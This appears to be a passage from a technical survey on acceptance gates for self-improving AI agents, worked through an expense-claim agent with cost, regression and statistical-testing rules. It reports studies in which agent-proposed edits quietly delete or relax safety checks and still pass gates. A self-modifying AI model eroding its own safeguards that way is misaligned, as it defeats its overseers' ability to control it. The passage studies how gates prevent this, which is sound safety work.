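Sometimes the best update is one that improves a safety constraint. The expense agent might propose requiring approval above €300 instead of €500, or checking that the approving manager is not also the claimant. A gate that forbids any edit to the rules would reject both changes, even if they made the agent safer.

Soni lets the system adopt changes that tighten its policy, provided they pass the tests, and sends those that loosen it to a person. In one example, the system lowered the risk score at which it notifies someone from 0.80 to 0.59. A fixed program decides the direction of each change, so the proposer can't simply describe a change as stricter. If *P* is the set of actions that the old constraint permits and *P′* the set that the new one permits, the change is a tightening when

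$$P'\subseteq P.$$

Many changes tighten a constraint in some cases and loosen it in others. If a new rule requires approval from any colleague for claims above €300, it blocks some payments that the old rule allowed, but it also allows a €600 payment that no manager has seen. Such a change does not count as a tightening, so a person has to review it.

Whether a change weakens or strengthens a constraint is also hard to judge when the constraint is ordinary text. In the GEPA runs of *Masked Erosion*, a judge flagged 17 rewrites as weakening a safety check, but 13 of them had replaced the check with a stricter rule. Hossain and Mahmud's tool similarly can't always distinguish a narrower setting from a wider one, so it rejects every change to five of the six protected settings. It rejects even changes the owner requests in conversation, because it can't distinguish the owner from a stranger.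 The owner must instead edit the file directly.

A change that really does tighten a constraint can also do damage. If the agent narrows the list of people who may contact it, it may lock out the person who is supposed to stop it. A long series of tighter limits could leave it unable to pay anyone. Mao and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with SafeEvolve, their method for checking saved skills. When a skill looks unsafe, SafeEvolve can delete or narrow parts of it but cannot add text. In one agent, it cut harm in later sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also removed steps that some harmless tasks needed. The permitted half of each boundary pair guards against this.

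The company can also test a new constraint while keeping the old one. For a trial period, the payment system allows an action only if both constraints permit it, so the new one can add restrictions but not remove any. The log lists every claim on which they disagree, and a person can read those claims before deciding whether to retire the old constraint.

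## Cost limits on the updated system and on testing it

Suppose a candidate gets more claims right, breaks nothing and respects every safety constraint, but each claim costs 60 cents and takes four minutes, up from 20 cents and one minute with the incumbent. The company has to decide whether the gain is worth the extra money, time, tokens and tool calls for each claim. It also has to pay for testing every candidate, including those it rejects.

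The company pays to run a version on every claim while that version is in service, but it pays for a test only once. Published figures often combine these two costs. Gao, Geng and colleagues noted in their 2025 survey that studies sometimes report total spending but rarely show how much of it went to self-improvement.

Tayebati and colleagues report task and repair spending separately. Over their 16 pairs of runs, task spending rose 19%, from $177.06 to $211.46. Repair added $92.90, bringing the total to 1.72 times the cost of the unmodified agent. The 19% increase is the better guide to what the updated agent costs to run. Total cost ranged from 0.81 times the original in one pair to 5.7 times in another. The highest ratio came from a retail customer service test with GPT-5.6-Luna, where task spending rose from $1.08 to $2.53, repair added $3.63, and the task-completion score rose by 0.012.

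The delay was worse. The paper reports that tasks took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long, although its figures for individual runs imply 2.0 to 8.8. Most of the delay comes from the monitoring software, because the agent waits after every turn for the software to score its work. An employee waiting for an answer would experience that delay as part of the system's running time, even if the accepted rules themselves added none.

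### Why a gate that counts only accuracy raises costs

Suppose the expense agent makes the right decision to approve or refuse a claim 80% of the time. An update makes it work through each claim three times and take the majority decision. If the errors are independent, accuracy rises to

$$0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.896,$$

and the cost triples. A gate that looks only at accuracy accepts the update. It will also accept longer instructions and extra checks whenever they seem to help a little.

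A gate that requires an accuracy gain rejects the deletion of a redundant rule, because the deletion saves tokens but leaves accuracy unchanged. Useless rules that passed the gate by luck therefore stay in the prompt, and the agent's token use rarely falls.

*HarnessPro* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. RHO, an earlier method that selects harnesses for task success alone, raised GPT-5.5's pass rate from 59% to 80% and its cost per task from $1.88 to $2.68. Much of the extra cost was unnecessary, although the higher pass rate may well be worth paying for. HarnessPro, which also considers cost, produced one harness that passed 80.7% of tasks at $1.97 each and another that passed 79.0% at $1.26. It rejects any candidate with a lower pass rate than the original harness, then drops any candidate if another is better on pass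 rate or cost and no worse on the other. The dollar figures cover the finished agent's work but not the search that produced it.

When an update raises both accuracy and cost, *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* recommends comparing it with the old harness on an equal budget. For example, if an updated expense agent costs three times as much to run as the old one, the company should also run the old one three times and take a vote among its answers. The update's new rules may add nothing beyond what the extra computing would have achieved.

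### Three ways to limit running cost

The company could cap the cost of any single claim, the average cost relative to the incumbent's, or the cost per correct claim (total cost divided by the number of claims the agent gets right). Suppose the incumbent settles 80 of 100 claims correctly at an average of $0.20 per claim, or $0.25 per correct claim. The company could then set limits of $1.00 for any claim, a 10% rise in the average, and no rise in the cost per correct claim.

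| Update | Correct claims | Most expensive claim | Average cost | Cost per correct claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second check on every claim | 94 | $0.80 (pass) | $0.23 (fail) | $0.245 (pass) |
| Retries until two answers agree | 86 | $6.00 (fail) | $0.21 (pass) | $0.244 (pass) |
| Longer instructions | 81 | $0.75 (pass) | $0.21 (pass) | $0.259 (fail) |
| Less reasoning on every claim | 60 | $0.40 (pass) | $0.12 (pass) | $0.200 (pass) |

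The update with less reasoning passes all three limits and has the lowest cost per correct claim, but it gets 20 more claims wrong. Similarly, when Pan and colleagues set RHO's harness to low reasoning effort, the cost per solved task on SWE-Bench Pro fell from $3.35 to $1.83, but the pass rate also fell, from 80% to 59%. A limit on cost per success therefore works only alongside a minimum success rate.

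The company can avoid part of this problem by including the cost of mistakes. If correcting a wrong claim takes $5 of an accountant's time, 100 claims cost the company $120 with the incumbent, $53 with the second check and $212 with less reasoning. The second check is the best update in the table on that measure, although it breaks the limit on the average. A limit relative to the incumbent is a useful warning of rising cost, but it doesn't account for the benefits of the extra spending.

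Costs also vary between runs, so a measured average cost is subject to sampling error, just as measured accuracy is. Suppose the difference in cost between the two versions has a standard deviation of 20 cents per claim. A candidate that really costs 15% more than the incumbent will still appear to meet the 10% limit in about 19% of tests on 300 claims.

### The slowest and most expensive claims

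In the table, the agent with retries costs $0.21 per claim on average. One of the hundred claims cost $6.00, while the other 99 averaged about $0.15, less than before. A company that looked only at the overall average would see just a one-cent increase. Nothing limits the number of retries, so if two readings of a smudged receipt never agree, the agent can keep retrying indefinitely and the employee gets no answer.

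The gate should therefore also check a high percentile, such as the cost that 99% of claims stay below. Only three claims in a suite of 300 lie above that point, so the estimate is rough, and the suite may contain none of the claims that send the agent into a loop. A hard stop in software gives firmer protection. One of Pan and colleagues' harnesses estimates each task's difficulty in advance and sets a budget. For a standard command-line task, software reminds the agent after 14 tool calls to avoid redundant checks. After 26 calls it tells the agent to finish and verify its work, and after 44 it blocks further calls.

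A stop of this kind can lower accuracy. Adding only budget reminders to RHO's harness lowered the cost per SWE-Bench Pro task from $2.68 to $1.75, but the pass rate fell from 80% to 75%. On Terminal-Bench 2, the reminders lowered the cost by 16% with no change in the pass rate. The company should test the candidate with the stop switched on and count an interrupted claim as a failure. It should also check the state in which the agent leaves an interrupted claim, since a stop between approving the claim and recording the payment could lead to a second payment.

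### Small increases that compound

A limit relative to the incumbent resets after every accepted update. If each update may add 10% to the cost, ten updates can raise it to

$$1.10^{10}\approx2.6$$

times the original. A claim that cost 20 cents then costs 52 cents, and after twenty updates it may cost $1.35. The expense company needs a fixed ceiling as well, such as 30 cents per claim. At 10% per update, the agent would stay below that ceiling for four updates and exceed it on the fifth. From then on, any update that adds cost has to come with a saving elsewhere, which gives the proposer a reason to remove old rules.

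In one run, Tayebati and colleagues' agent lost its advantage as its rules accumulated. Between the first and last quarters of the run, its input tokens per turn rose from 1.50 to 2.52 times the unmodified agent's. The gate tested each rule's effect on task scores but had no limit on tokens.

A dollar limit can loosen without anyone noticing. If the provider halves its prices, the agent can read twice as many tokens for the same money, and the delay may grow. A second limit on time or tokens prevents this. The company may have good reason to raise either limit, but it should do so as a separate decision, not as a side effect of accepting an update.

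### What it costs to test one candidate

Suppose the gate runs 300 cases five times on both versions, at $0.20 a run. One candidate then costs

$$300\times5\times2\times\$0.20=\$600.$$

If each run takes two minutes and ten run at a time, the test takes ten hours. Testing twenty candidates costs $12,000. The company could run the incumbent once and compare all twenty candidates with those results, which would reduce the cost to $6,300. But if the incumbent happened to do badly in those runs, every candidate would look better than it is.

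The savings from an accepted update have to cover the cost of testing the rejected ones as well. At the pass rate in *Veritas*, one edit in eight, testing costs $4,800 per accepted update. An update that prevents two errors in every 100 claims, at $5 per error, saves 10 cents per claim and recovers that cost after 48,000 claims. If it also adds two cents per claim to the running cost, it needs 60,000 claims. A firm with 10,000 claims a year would then take six years to recover the testing cost, which is probably longer than the rule stays useful.

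Studies of self-improving agents show that writing the updates accounts for little of the cost. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), which follows how such agents change over a run, used 1.838 billion tokens in its main experiments, worth about 36,280 yuan at list prices. Writing and revising the updates took about 6% of the tokens, and running tasks and testing candidates took the rest.

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) made the most direct comparison in *The RSI Tax*. They ran several self-improvement methods on a sequence of software and command-line tasks with two models, and counted the tokens used for the tasks separately from those used for improvement. Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, three methods that test their candidates, used between 1.09 and 3.93 times as many tokens for improvement as for the tasks. Testing accounted for 75% to 94% of the improvement tokens. In one setting, EvoSkill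 used 497 million tokens to retest versions it already had and 182 million on the 89 tasks.

A much simpler method matched or exceeded the accuracy of the other three in every setting, with 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. After every four tasks, the model revised a short note about its recent failures, and the system adopted the note without testing it. On the command-line tasks with DeepSeek, Meta-Harness produced an agent that used fewer tokens on the tasks, 184 million compared with 214 million for the notes, but it had already used 578 million on improvement. If the difference per task continued and nobody tested another update, Meta-Harness would need about 1,600 more tasks before its total token use matched that of the notes.

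This result is a reason to avoid expensive tests that provide little evidence, but it is only weak evidence against testing itself. Meta-Harness and EvoSkill tested their candidates on two or four recent tasks, too few to reliably distinguish a good update from a bad one. The comparison used only one order of tasks, and in the DeepSeek example the notes beat Meta-Harness by one task out of 89. Zhang, Li and Wang also did not measure whether an untested note broke a safety constraint. Their figures count tokens, not money. About 98% of the improvement tokens for Meta-Harness and EvoSkill were input tokens, which usually cost less than output tokens, so the difference in money may be smaller.

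### Testing in stages

The gate can save money by running cheap checks first and the full suite only on candidates that pass them. The gate in *HarnessX* checks paperwork and code before it checks for regressions, and stops at the first failure.

For the expense agent, suppose software rejects 5 of 20 candidates at almost no cost because they edit a protected file or fail to start. The other 15 each run once on 30 cases, for $90 in all, and 10 of them fail badly. The remaining five take the full test at $600 each, bringing the total to $3,090, about a quarter of the cost of testing all 20 in full. A sequential test can save more by stopping the full run once the evidence is clear.

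Early screening can also discard good updates. Suppose a candidate is truly 5 percentage points better than the incumbent, with a 10% chance of a win on each case and a 5% chance of a loss. A 20-case screen that rejects any candidate scoring lower than the incumbent would discard this one about 18% of the time, or about 39% if it also rejects ties. A small screen should therefore reject only clear failures. Small screens also tend to discard updates that help only with rare claims.

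*Task-CoEvolve* (Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki, 2026) tested how well a subset of tasks can replace the full set. Its method favours tasks that some earlier versions solved and others did not, since a task that every version solves does not help rank them. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 with GPT-5.6 Luna, using 20% of the tasks for each candidate cut the cost of the search from $117 to $30. The version selected this way solved one fewer of the 89 tasks than the version selected using all of them. Time fell by less, from 22.2 to 11.5 hours, because a few long tasks determined how long each test took and writing the candidates took as long as before.

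The ranking was much less reliable than that result suggests. The researchers took 60 candidates from a text-classification run and scored them all on the full validation set. When scores were estimated from 20% of the cases, their rank correlation with the full scores was 0.62. The candidate with the highest estimate ranked 12th on the full set, scoring 51.3% compared with 54.7% for the best. With 7% of the cases, the correlation fell to 0.13. A 20% sample may be good enough to choose ten candidates for a full test, but not to choose the best one.

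An acceptance gate that chose tasks the way Miyai and colleagues do could also miss regressions, because it would rarely test tasks that every earlier version solved. The company would have to add protected cases and safety-boundary cases to every screen.

The final test should use different cases from the screen, because reusing the screen's cases would inflate the scores of updates that passed partly by luck (the winner's curse). A 30-case screen also cannot replace the full safety tests, because it would miss most rare violations.

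Spending less effort on changes unlikely to help also lowers costs. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) trains a model to predict the effects of changes to an agent. Using the model selectively cost 18% less over 40 rounds than using it for every revision, and gave a 3.6% higher score on an equal token budget. Predictions can determine which candidates to develop or test first, but a candidate still has to pass the gate on measured results.

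## Combining the criteria into one rule

Suppose the gate has tested four candidates for the expense agent and measured each one's gain, regressions, safety violations and cost. It now needs a rule to turn these results into a decision.

The wins and losses come from 300 fresh ordinary claims, of which the incumbent gets 240 right. The regressions are losses, confirmed by further runs, on 150 protected cases. The violations come from 300 runs of the safety cases. The evidence is the e-value from ZayxShawn's test. A relative cost of 1.05 means 5% more per claim than the incumbent.

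| Candidate | Wins / losses | Evidence | Regressions | Violations | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 / 12 | 46.8 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| B | 11 / 2 | 21.6 | 1 | 0 | 1.08 |
| C | 5 / 3 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| D | 20 / 4 | 208 | 6 | 0 | 1.05 |

The company requires evidence of at least 20, at most two regressions, no safety violations and a relative cost of at most 1.10. Only B passes. A violated a safety constraint, C lacks sufficient evidence of a gain, and D breaks six protected cases.

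### Adding up the results

A weighted sum would give very different results for the same candidates. If each net win adds one point, each regression subtracts one and each violation subtracts ten, A scores 18 − 1 − 10 = 7, B scores 8, C scores 2 and D scores 10. A rule that accepts any positive total would accept all four, and D would rank first.

A heavier penalty doesn't solve this. At 20 points per violation, A's total drops to −3. But if the company tests twice as many ordinary claims, A will have about 36 net wins and a total of 15, even though its conduct on the safety cases hasn't changed.

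A sum works well for results in the same unit, such as the cost of the accountant's time and the agent's running cost.

### Requiring every condition

The company's own rule requires an update to meet every condition, which suits criteria that protect different things. *ETA* (2026) describes such a rule for agents that control robots. The model may propose changes to its written skills, but it cannot rewrite the tools, controllers or safety rules. The system compares the current and updated versions on the same tasks, with the same random seeds and budget, and rejects an update that shows no gain or reduces safety.

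The drawback is that a near miss counts as a complete failure. A candidate with three regressions fails even if its evidence is 5,000, while one with two regressions and evidence of 20 passes. The rule also treats keeping the incumbent as the safe choice, which it may not be. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* notes that rejecting an update after a task's rules have changed may preserve an obsolete rule. For example, if the company changes its travel policy, the incumbent is wrong from that day on.

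### A strict order of priority

A strict priority order compares versions on the most important criterion first and uses the next one only to break ties. Suppose the company ranks violations first, then regressions, net wins and cost. A drops out because of its violation. C then beats B and D because it has no regressions, and under this order a single regression outweighs any number of repairs. The company therefore adopts the candidate with the weakest evidence of a gain.

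*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) uses a less strict version of such an order when a robot chooses between possible actions. At each level, the robot keeps every action whose score is within a set tolerance of the best, so small random differences don't decide the outcome. An action eliminated at one level can't return by doing well at a lower one. With a tolerance of two regressions, B and C would both pass the second level, and B would then be chosen because it has more net wins.

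A tolerance can also make the choices form a cycle. Suppose versions X, Y and Z fail 0, 2 and 4 protected cases, and each handles more ordinary claims than the one before. With a tolerance of two, Y beats X and Z beats Y on ordinary claims, but X beats Z on protected cases. A system that compared each candidate only with the current version could adopt X, Y and Z in turn and then return to X.

Fixed limits avoid the circle. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes an agent that must satisfy higher requirements before it considers lower ones. In its example, a robot may refuse to take the car to fetch coffee because doing so would break the requirement not to kill. The company can apply fixed limits first and use the priority order only to choose between candidate updates that meet all of them.

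### Keeping several versions

The gate could also postpone the choice by keeping every version that no other version dominates. One version dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. None of the four candidates dominates another, but C dominates the incumbent on the measured results if the incumbent had no violations. In that case, the company would drop the incumbent and keep all four candidates, including the one that broke a safety constraint.

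With four criteria, usually neither of two versions dominates the other. If the scores on the criteria are unrelated, the chance that one dominates is only one in eight, and on average about 11 of 20 versions will be non-dominated. Dominance is therefore better suited to searching for versions than to choosing which one to deploy.

Keeping several versions in service can be useful if each handles the tasks it does best. In its multi-version mode, *HarnessX* creates a new version when an edit helps some tasks and harms others, and it checks each edit for regressions only on the tasks assigned to the version being edited. The run with several versions used 108 million tokens, compared with 144 million for the run with one. If D's six regressions all concern mileage, the company could send mileage claims to the incumbent and the rest to D. But the step that sorts the claims would then be part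 of the agent, so the gate would have to test it too.

Stored versions can also become unsafe without changing. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that, in controlled tests of authorisation tasks, an update could pass the whole initial test suite and then become unsafe when permission started to depend on a new factor. Such versions stayed in use because of their old scores, even though the archive held versions that were correct. Refreshing the archive's scores improved safety in these tests, so the company should rerun the safety cases on every stored version whenever its approval rules change.

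### Should an equally good, cheaper version pass?

C costs 10% less than the incumbent and may be just as accurate. The company's rule rejects it because five wins and three losses are no evidence of a gain. That seems wasteful, since the company would like to pay less for the same work.

To accept such a candidate, the gate must instead require evidence that C is cheaper and that any loss of accuracy stays within a non-inferiority margin.

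If the margin is one percentage point, C just meets it. Its measured gain is 0.7 points, and the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 0.9 points below zero. Its measured saving is 2 cents a claim, and if the difference in cost has the same 20-cent standard deviation as before, the lower end for the saving is about 0.1 cents. Both results are too close to be conclusive, especially because the usual approximation is unreliable with only eight discordant claims. If the two versions are equally accurate and keep disagreeing at this rate, the company needs about 1,650 claims for an 80% chance of meeting the margin.

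*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a rule that could accommodate this case. An update must improve at least one primary objective by a stated amount, and it must not reduce any protected capability by more than a stated limit. Cost could be the primary objective and accuracy the protected capability in one series of updates, with the roles reversed in another. The company must choose the roles before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could justify an update that failed to improve accuracy by pointing to a lower cost.

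Losses within the margin could add up over many updates, so Lonkar compares protected capabilities with a fixed reference version instead of the incumbent. Replacing the reference requires a separate test with its own tolerated loss. If the company tolerates a two-point loss against the current reference and has replaced the reference three times, tolerating a one-point loss each time, the agent can be at most five points below the original, as long as all the tests' confidence bounds hold.

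The stronger objection to accepting C concerns safety. An update that deletes a redundant safeguard also looks like an equally good version that uses fewer resources. In one set of runs in *Masked Erosion*, deleting any one safeguard made almost no difference to task success. A gate that accepted any higher score let through 48% of the proposed deletions, while one that required a statistically significant gain let through 4%. Requiring a significant gain therefore protected the safeguards by accident, and a rule that accepts equally good candidates would remove that protection.

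The protection fails when a safeguard lowers task success, because deleting it then brings a real gain. Where one safeguard lowered task success by 15 points, the gate with the significance test kept all six harnesses protected when it used 20 tasks per decision, but none when it used 40, because the larger test was better at detecting the gain from deletion. In other runs, a model was told to make the harness cheaper, and seven of the ten accepted edits to safety text relaxed a check. When each rewritten check worked alone, it let through 19 percentage points more harm than the original.

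C should therefore be able to pass, but only if the update passes a test designed for savings and either leaves the text of every safeguard unchanged or passes the tests that remove one safeguard at a time.

### Error rates when every test must pass

Requiring every test has a convenient statistical property, which statisticians call the intersection-union principle. Suppose a candidate fails one of the criteria, say because it is no more accurate than the incumbent. The gate can accept it only if it passes the accuracy test, among others, so

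$$P(\text{accept})\le P(\text{pass the accuracy test})\le 0.05.$$

The same holds for each of the other criteria. The company doesn't need to divide its 5% between the four tests, as it would if passing any one of them were enough. It still needs to account for errors across many candidates.

The principle holds only if each test requires strong evidence that the candidate meets the condition, and not all four of the company's conditions do. The evidence threshold of 20 gives a 5% error level. A candidate that breaks a constraint in 1% of runs has just under a 5% chance of passing the limit of zero violations in 300 runs. If the 150 protected cases were a random sample, a candidate that breaks 4% of such cases would have about a 6% chance of passing the limit of two regressions. But a candidate whose true cost is exactly at the limit will pass the cost test about half the time.

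That last error level could be acceptable. The company would need more than 15,000 claims to have an 80% chance of proving that a true relative cost of 1.08 is below 1.10. Slight overspending does little harm and shows up on the next bill, whereas a leak of an employee's bank details cannot be undone.

Good candidates pay for the extra protection. If a good candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests, its chance of passing all four is

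$$0.9^4\approx0.66.$$

With ten such tests, the chance would be 35%. The chance can be higher if the tests are correlated, but if they tend to fail on different occasions, it can be as low as 60% with four tests. Four independent tests each need about 97.4% power to restore an overall chance of 90%. For a test at the 5% level, that takes roughly 50% more cases.

Lonkar uses a stricter guarantee, dividing one error budget over all candidates and all tests. Half of the budget goes to checking the grader against a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of experts. With a budget of 5% and four measures, each of the first candidate's confidence bounds has an error level of only 0.38%.

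Lonkar's rule needs a lot of data to accept good updates reliably. In a simulation with invented candidates, it accepted between 53% and 76% of updates with a true gain of 25 points when it had 5,000 test cases and 5,000 grader checks per measure for each candidate. With 20,000 of each, it accepted all of them. When the grader overrated candidates by 25 points, the rule never accepted a harmful update, while the same rule without the grader check accepted at least one in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated runs.

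### Gains large enough to cover possible losses

An all-conditions rule can also work with just two measurements, the gain on tasks the incumbent fails and the change on tasks it gets right. Cai and colleagues call their version Two-Gate validation. (It has nothing to do with the rule of the same name by Wang, Dorchen and Jin, which limits the designs a system can reach.)

Let *Z* be the share of tasks that the incumbent fails, *g* the candidate's average gain on them, and *h* its average change on the rest, which Cai and colleagues call retained tasks. The change in the overall score is

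$$\Delta J = Zg+(1-Z)h.$$

The rule caps the average size of the change on retained tasks, in either direction, at δ. In the worst case the whole change is a loss, so *h* is at least −δ and

$$\Delta J\ge Zg-(1-Z)\delta.$$

The candidate is therefore an improvement whenever

$$g>\frac{1-Z}{Z}\,\delta.$$

If the failure rate is 20% and the allowed change is 0.05, the right-hand side is 4 × 0.05 = 0.20, so the candidate must raise the success rate on failed tasks by more than 20 percentage points on average.

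To account for estimation error, the full rule subtracts an allowance from the measured gain and adds allowances to the possible loss, which raises this requirement. If the allowances are 0.01 for the failed tasks' contribution to the overall score, 0.02 for the failure rate and 0.02 for the change on retained tasks, the required contribution rises from 0.04 to about 0.067. The failed tasks must then gain about 34 points.

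Noise can also use up the allowed change. In their trial, Cai and colleagues ran each version three times per task and took the absolute difference between the two averages. If both versions get a claim right 90% of the time, that difference will still average 0.15, three times the 0.05 allowed in the example. An allowance of 0.05 could also let through an update that fails every time on 12 of the 240 claims the incumbent gets right, so the company still needs its protected cases.

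### The performance ceiling

The better the incumbent, the less a candidate can gain on the tasks it fails, while the possible loss on retained tasks stays almost the same. At some point no candidate can pass. Cai and colleagues show that the rule can accept an update only if the incumbent's score *J* satisfies

$$J<1-(1-Z)\delta-\varepsilon,$$

where ε is the total allowance for estimation error. If every task either succeeds or fails, *J* is simply 1 − *Z*. An allowed change of 0.05 then puts the ceiling at about 95.2%, even with perfect measurement. A total error allowance of 0.05 lowers it to about 90.5%.

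This ceiling comes from the rule, not the agent, because the rule counts against each candidate the largest loss it might have caused. Candidate B fixed 11 of the 60 claims that the incumbent got wrong, or 18%, which is below the required 20%, although it broke only 2 of the other 240.

Cai and colleagues therefore propose an alternative rule, which accepts a candidate if its gain on failed tasks exceeds its own measured losses after allowances for error, and if those losses stay below a cap. B's margin is (11 − 2)/300, or 3 points, so B passes if the allowances total less than that. Cai and colleagues prove that this rule can accept real improvements above the old ceiling.

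The remaining limit is the number of runs needed to evaluate an update. If the incumbent's score is a distance *u* from perfect, any reliable procedure needs a number of runs that grows at least in proportion to 1/*u* in the worst case. The design that Cai and colleagues prove sufficient needs many more, because both the number of tasks and the runs per task grow roughly in proportion to 1/*u*². Halving *u* therefore at least doubles the runs needed in the worst case, and multiplies the runs in their design by about 16.

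They also ran a trial on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming, where three methods produced 288 proposed changes to a harness. On separate tasks with repeated runs, between 26% and 39% of each method's proposals appeared to meet the target for gain and retention. The gate used 48 validation tasks per decision and accepted two of the 288 proposals. It rejected one edit with an estimated contribution of 14.6 points because the lower confidence bound was 3.8, below the target of 5. Further tests supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the separate tasks.

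The trial is good evidence that a gate may reject improvements only because it has too little data. It is weaker evidence about the guarantee, because the target allowed an average change of 0.50 on retained tasks. By the formula above, meeting that target ensures an overall gain only if the incumbent fails more than 90% of its tasks.

### SAGE

SAGE, the gate of Wang and colleagues, combines a limit on regressions with a test of the gain, and both use the same wins and losses. If a candidate has *w* wins and *l* losses, the first safeguard requires that

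$$w-\lambda l>0,$$

where λ is at least 1 and sets how many wins it takes to make up for a loss. It also caps the share of the incumbent's solved cases that the candidate may break. This puts a weighted sum inside an all-conditions rule, which is reasonable because wins and losses are both counts of cases.

The second safeguard tests whether the wins could be due to chance. A candidate at the break-even point would win a share λ/(1 + λ) of the discordant cases. SAGE calculates the probability that such a candidate would do at least as well as the tested candidate, and accepts the tested candidate only if that probability is below a chosen level. When λ = 1, this is McNemar's fixed-size paired test.

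The result depends heavily on λ. With λ = 1, a 5% significance level and a 10% cap on lost cases, SAGE would accept A, B and D. SAGE has no test for safety violations, and D's six regressions lie outside the sample of ordinary claims. With λ = 2, all three would fail, because the probability rises from 1% to 14% for B, from 0.1% to 6% for D, and to roughly 30% for A.

Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with the usual rule of accepting any edit that raises the average score, using four language models and five benchmarks, for 20 settings in total. LiveMath has advanced mathematics questions, SpreadsheetBench has spreadsheet tasks, SearchQA and OfficeQA test question answering, and ALFWorld has household tasks in a text-based world. Both rules received edits from the same proposer, with equal numbers of proposals and tokens. The first table gives the percentage of previously solved items that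 accepted edits broke, under the usual rule and then under SAGE.

| Model | LiveMath | SpreadsheetBench | SearchQA | OfficeQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 36.5 → 0.0 | 16.6 → 0.0 | 4.8 → 3.7 | 42.8 → 0.0 | 2.5 → 1.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27.5 → 0.0 | 19.2 → 0.0 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 38.7 → 0.0 | 9.6 → 5.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 39.4 → 0.0 | 13.5 → 0.0 | 5.9 → 1.3 | 45.6 → 0.0 | 4.4 → 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 35.6 → 0.0 | 20.2 → 0.0 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 39.0 → 0.0 | 7.2 → 4.4 |

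The highest rate is 45.6%, above the 42.8% given as the top of the range in the paper's introduction. The second table gives the final scores.

| Model | LiveMath | SpreadsheetBench | SearchQA | OfficeQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 34.2 → 48.8 | 47.6 → 51.2 | 81.7 → 84.2 | 32.9 → 45.1 | 66.6 → 72.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.1 → 55.7 | 59.7 → 61.4 | 77.2 → 85.6 | 44.5 → 56.2 | 69.9 → 77.8 |
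| MiniMax-M3 | 31.0 → 47.6 | 51.7 → 54.1 | 80.2 → 87.1 | 43.2 → 60.1 | 62.9 → 74.4 |
| Qwen3.6 | 40.3 → 57.1 | 47.6 → 50.2 | 69.6 → 76.1 | 37.1 → 47.4 | 71.3 → 72.9 |

SAGE reduced regressions in 19 of the 20 settings, tied in the other, and had the higher final score in all 20. The average improvement was 8.7 points; the case-by-case comparison alone accounted for 6.2, and the significance test added 2.5. The largest gains were on LiveMath and OfficeQA, where the usual rule did the most damage.

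These results are more favourable to strict gates than those of Gao and colleagues, who found that the similar PACE gate did worse than greedy acceptance in four of six settings. The difference may arise because a strict gate has more to prevent when the proposer's edits break a third of the solved cases. It is hard to be sure, because Wang and colleagues don't report error bars or the number of accepted edits. Without that number, a regression rate of 0% could reflect many harmless updates or very few. They also acknowledge that their significance level applies to one comparison at a time, while the gate reuses its validation cases throughout a run.

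### When no candidate passes

Safe policy improvement in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, involves the same decision. According to Cai and colleagues, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses a confidence bound to test whether a new policy meets a stated performance requirement. When no new policy passes, a method like this needs to return a result such as "no solution found", which leaves the current policy in place.

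It helps to distinguish two reasons for keeping a self-modifying agent's incumbent version. Lonkar calls a candidate rejected if it breaks a hard constraint or the evidence shows that it misses a requirement, and inconclusive if it has not met the threshold but the data show no material harm. Candidate A is rejected, while C and the DS-1000 edit with too little evidence are inconclusive. The company can use this distinction to decide whether to look for a better update or pay for a larger test.

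Keeping the current version can also be unsafe. In the tests reported in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, a version that had become unsafe could stay in use because the gate rejected its replacements. Switching to an earlier version that passed the current safety tests helped.

### A complete rule

The rule below combines these parts for the expense agent. "Evidence" means an e-value for the statement in brackets, so the gate may check it after every batch.

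```
FIX BEFORE SEEING ANY CANDIDATE
  goal                  "better" or "cheaper"
  tolerated loss        0 points if "better", 1 point if "cheaper"
  evidence needed       20
  regressions allowed   2, and none on critical cases
  violations allowed    0 in 300 safety runs
  cost limits           1.10 x incumbent, and 30 cents per claim
  test size             up to 3 batches of 300 fresh claims

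DECIDE(candidate, incumbent)
  freeze the candidate
  if it fails to start or edits a protected file:  return REJECT
  if any safety run has a confirmed violation:     return REJECT
  if it breaks a critical case, or more than
     2 protected cases, after confirming runs:     return REJECT

  for each batch:
    run both versions on the same fresh claims
    if evidence(loss exceeds the tolerated loss) >= 20:
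        return REJECT

    if goal is "better":
        shown = evidence(candidate is more accurate) >= 20
    if goal is "cheaper":
        shown = evidence(loss is below 1 point) >= 20
                and evidence(candidate costs less) >= 20

    if shown and average cost is within both limits:
        return ACCEPT
    if shown and average cost is above a limit:
        return REJECT

  return UNDECIDED

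AFTER "REJECT" OR "UNDECIDED"
  if the incumbent passes the current safety cases:  keep it
  otherwise: restore the latest version that passes,
             or stop the agent from doing the task
```

When the goal is "better", the gate rejects A and D before it runs any ordinary claims, which saves the cost of that test. B passes after the first batch if its 30-cent limit also holds. C begins with evidence of 0.95 and stays undecided unless later batches clearly favour one version. If the company extends the test with more fresh claims, it must carry over the existing evidence, because starting again at 1 would give a useless candidate a second chance to pass.

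For long-running systems, each candidate's error level should come from a budget shared between candidates, and each candidate should be compared with a fixed reference on the protected cases. Lonkar also recommends a limited live trial before an accepted update becomes permanent, with stopping conditions set in advance. The candidate must not modify itself during the trial, because the company would then be watching a different agent from the one it tested.

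### Which thresholds are value judgements

Once the company has chosen an error level and the smallest gain it wants to detect, it can calculate the rule's evidence threshold and number of claims from them.

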